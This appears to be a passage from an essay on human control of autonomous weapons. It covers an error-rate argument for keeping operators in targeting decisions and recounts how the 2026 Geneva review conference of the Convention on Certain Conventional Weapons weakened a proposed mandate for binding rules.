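The objection does weaken the case for rules that require only that a person be present. Suppose targeting software is wrong about 2 percent of the targets it proposes. If operators can independently recognise half of these mistakes, the rate of wrongful attacks falls to 1 percent, though the operators will also reject some valid targets. If they approve everything, the rate stays at 2 percent and their presence only gives the army someone to blame. The case for keeping a person in the decision therefore depends on what that person can see or understand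 that the software misses.

Ramos's case shows another reason for humans to make the decisions, one that does not depend on accuracy. As soon as he learned of the mistake, he told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. The tracing condition describes a person in his position. Having such a person did not protect the two Rangers, but it meant that someone could explain what had happened.

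### The experts' text and the Geneva conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. A group of governmental experts has done most of the drafting.

Hepworth and colleagues note that by 2025 the group had moved away from "meaningful human control" and adopted "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new wording is flexible, like that of the American directive, but keeps the word "control". It can cover both a naval gun and a drone over a town. But it drops "meaningful", which Article 36 had chosen to exclude reflexive button-pressing, and "context-appropriate" does not clearly exclude it. A government could argue that during a missile attack it is appropriate for an operator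 to watch the computer fire and understand little of what it is doing.

The experts adopted their report in September 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report heavily watered down. Løvold compares how Russia and the United States weakened it with what they did two months later at the treaty's review conference in Geneva.

That conference was supposed to decide what would happen next. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. A clear majority of governments then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen supported a deadline of one year. Løvold's account shows how the proposal shrank:

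| When | What the draft would have had governments do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or perhaps "consider and formulate", a protocol or some other instrument |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
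| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Governments accepted the last version on 21 November. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting the instrument, again by consensus. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

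The United States and Russia were the main opponents of a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to the legal news service Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Løvold adds that the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

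Russia's legal argument is partly right. The law of war already applies to whoever launches an autonomous weapon, and it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. An operator who has no idea how a weapon chooses its targets has arguably not done so. But existing law does not specify how well the operator must understand the weapon, and a government could argue that jamming meant nothing better was feasible. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the campaign for a more specific protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating binding rules or were open to it.

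Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" and said that the consensus rule had made an immediate mandate for a treaty impossible. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules. Both reactions are understandable, because governments have agreed for the first time to write a text but have not agreed that it will contain any requirement about human control.

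Løvold thinks that governments which want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the convention, as they did with the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons could set a stricter standard for its members' operators, but it would probably not bind the countries that blocked the stronger text in Geneva.
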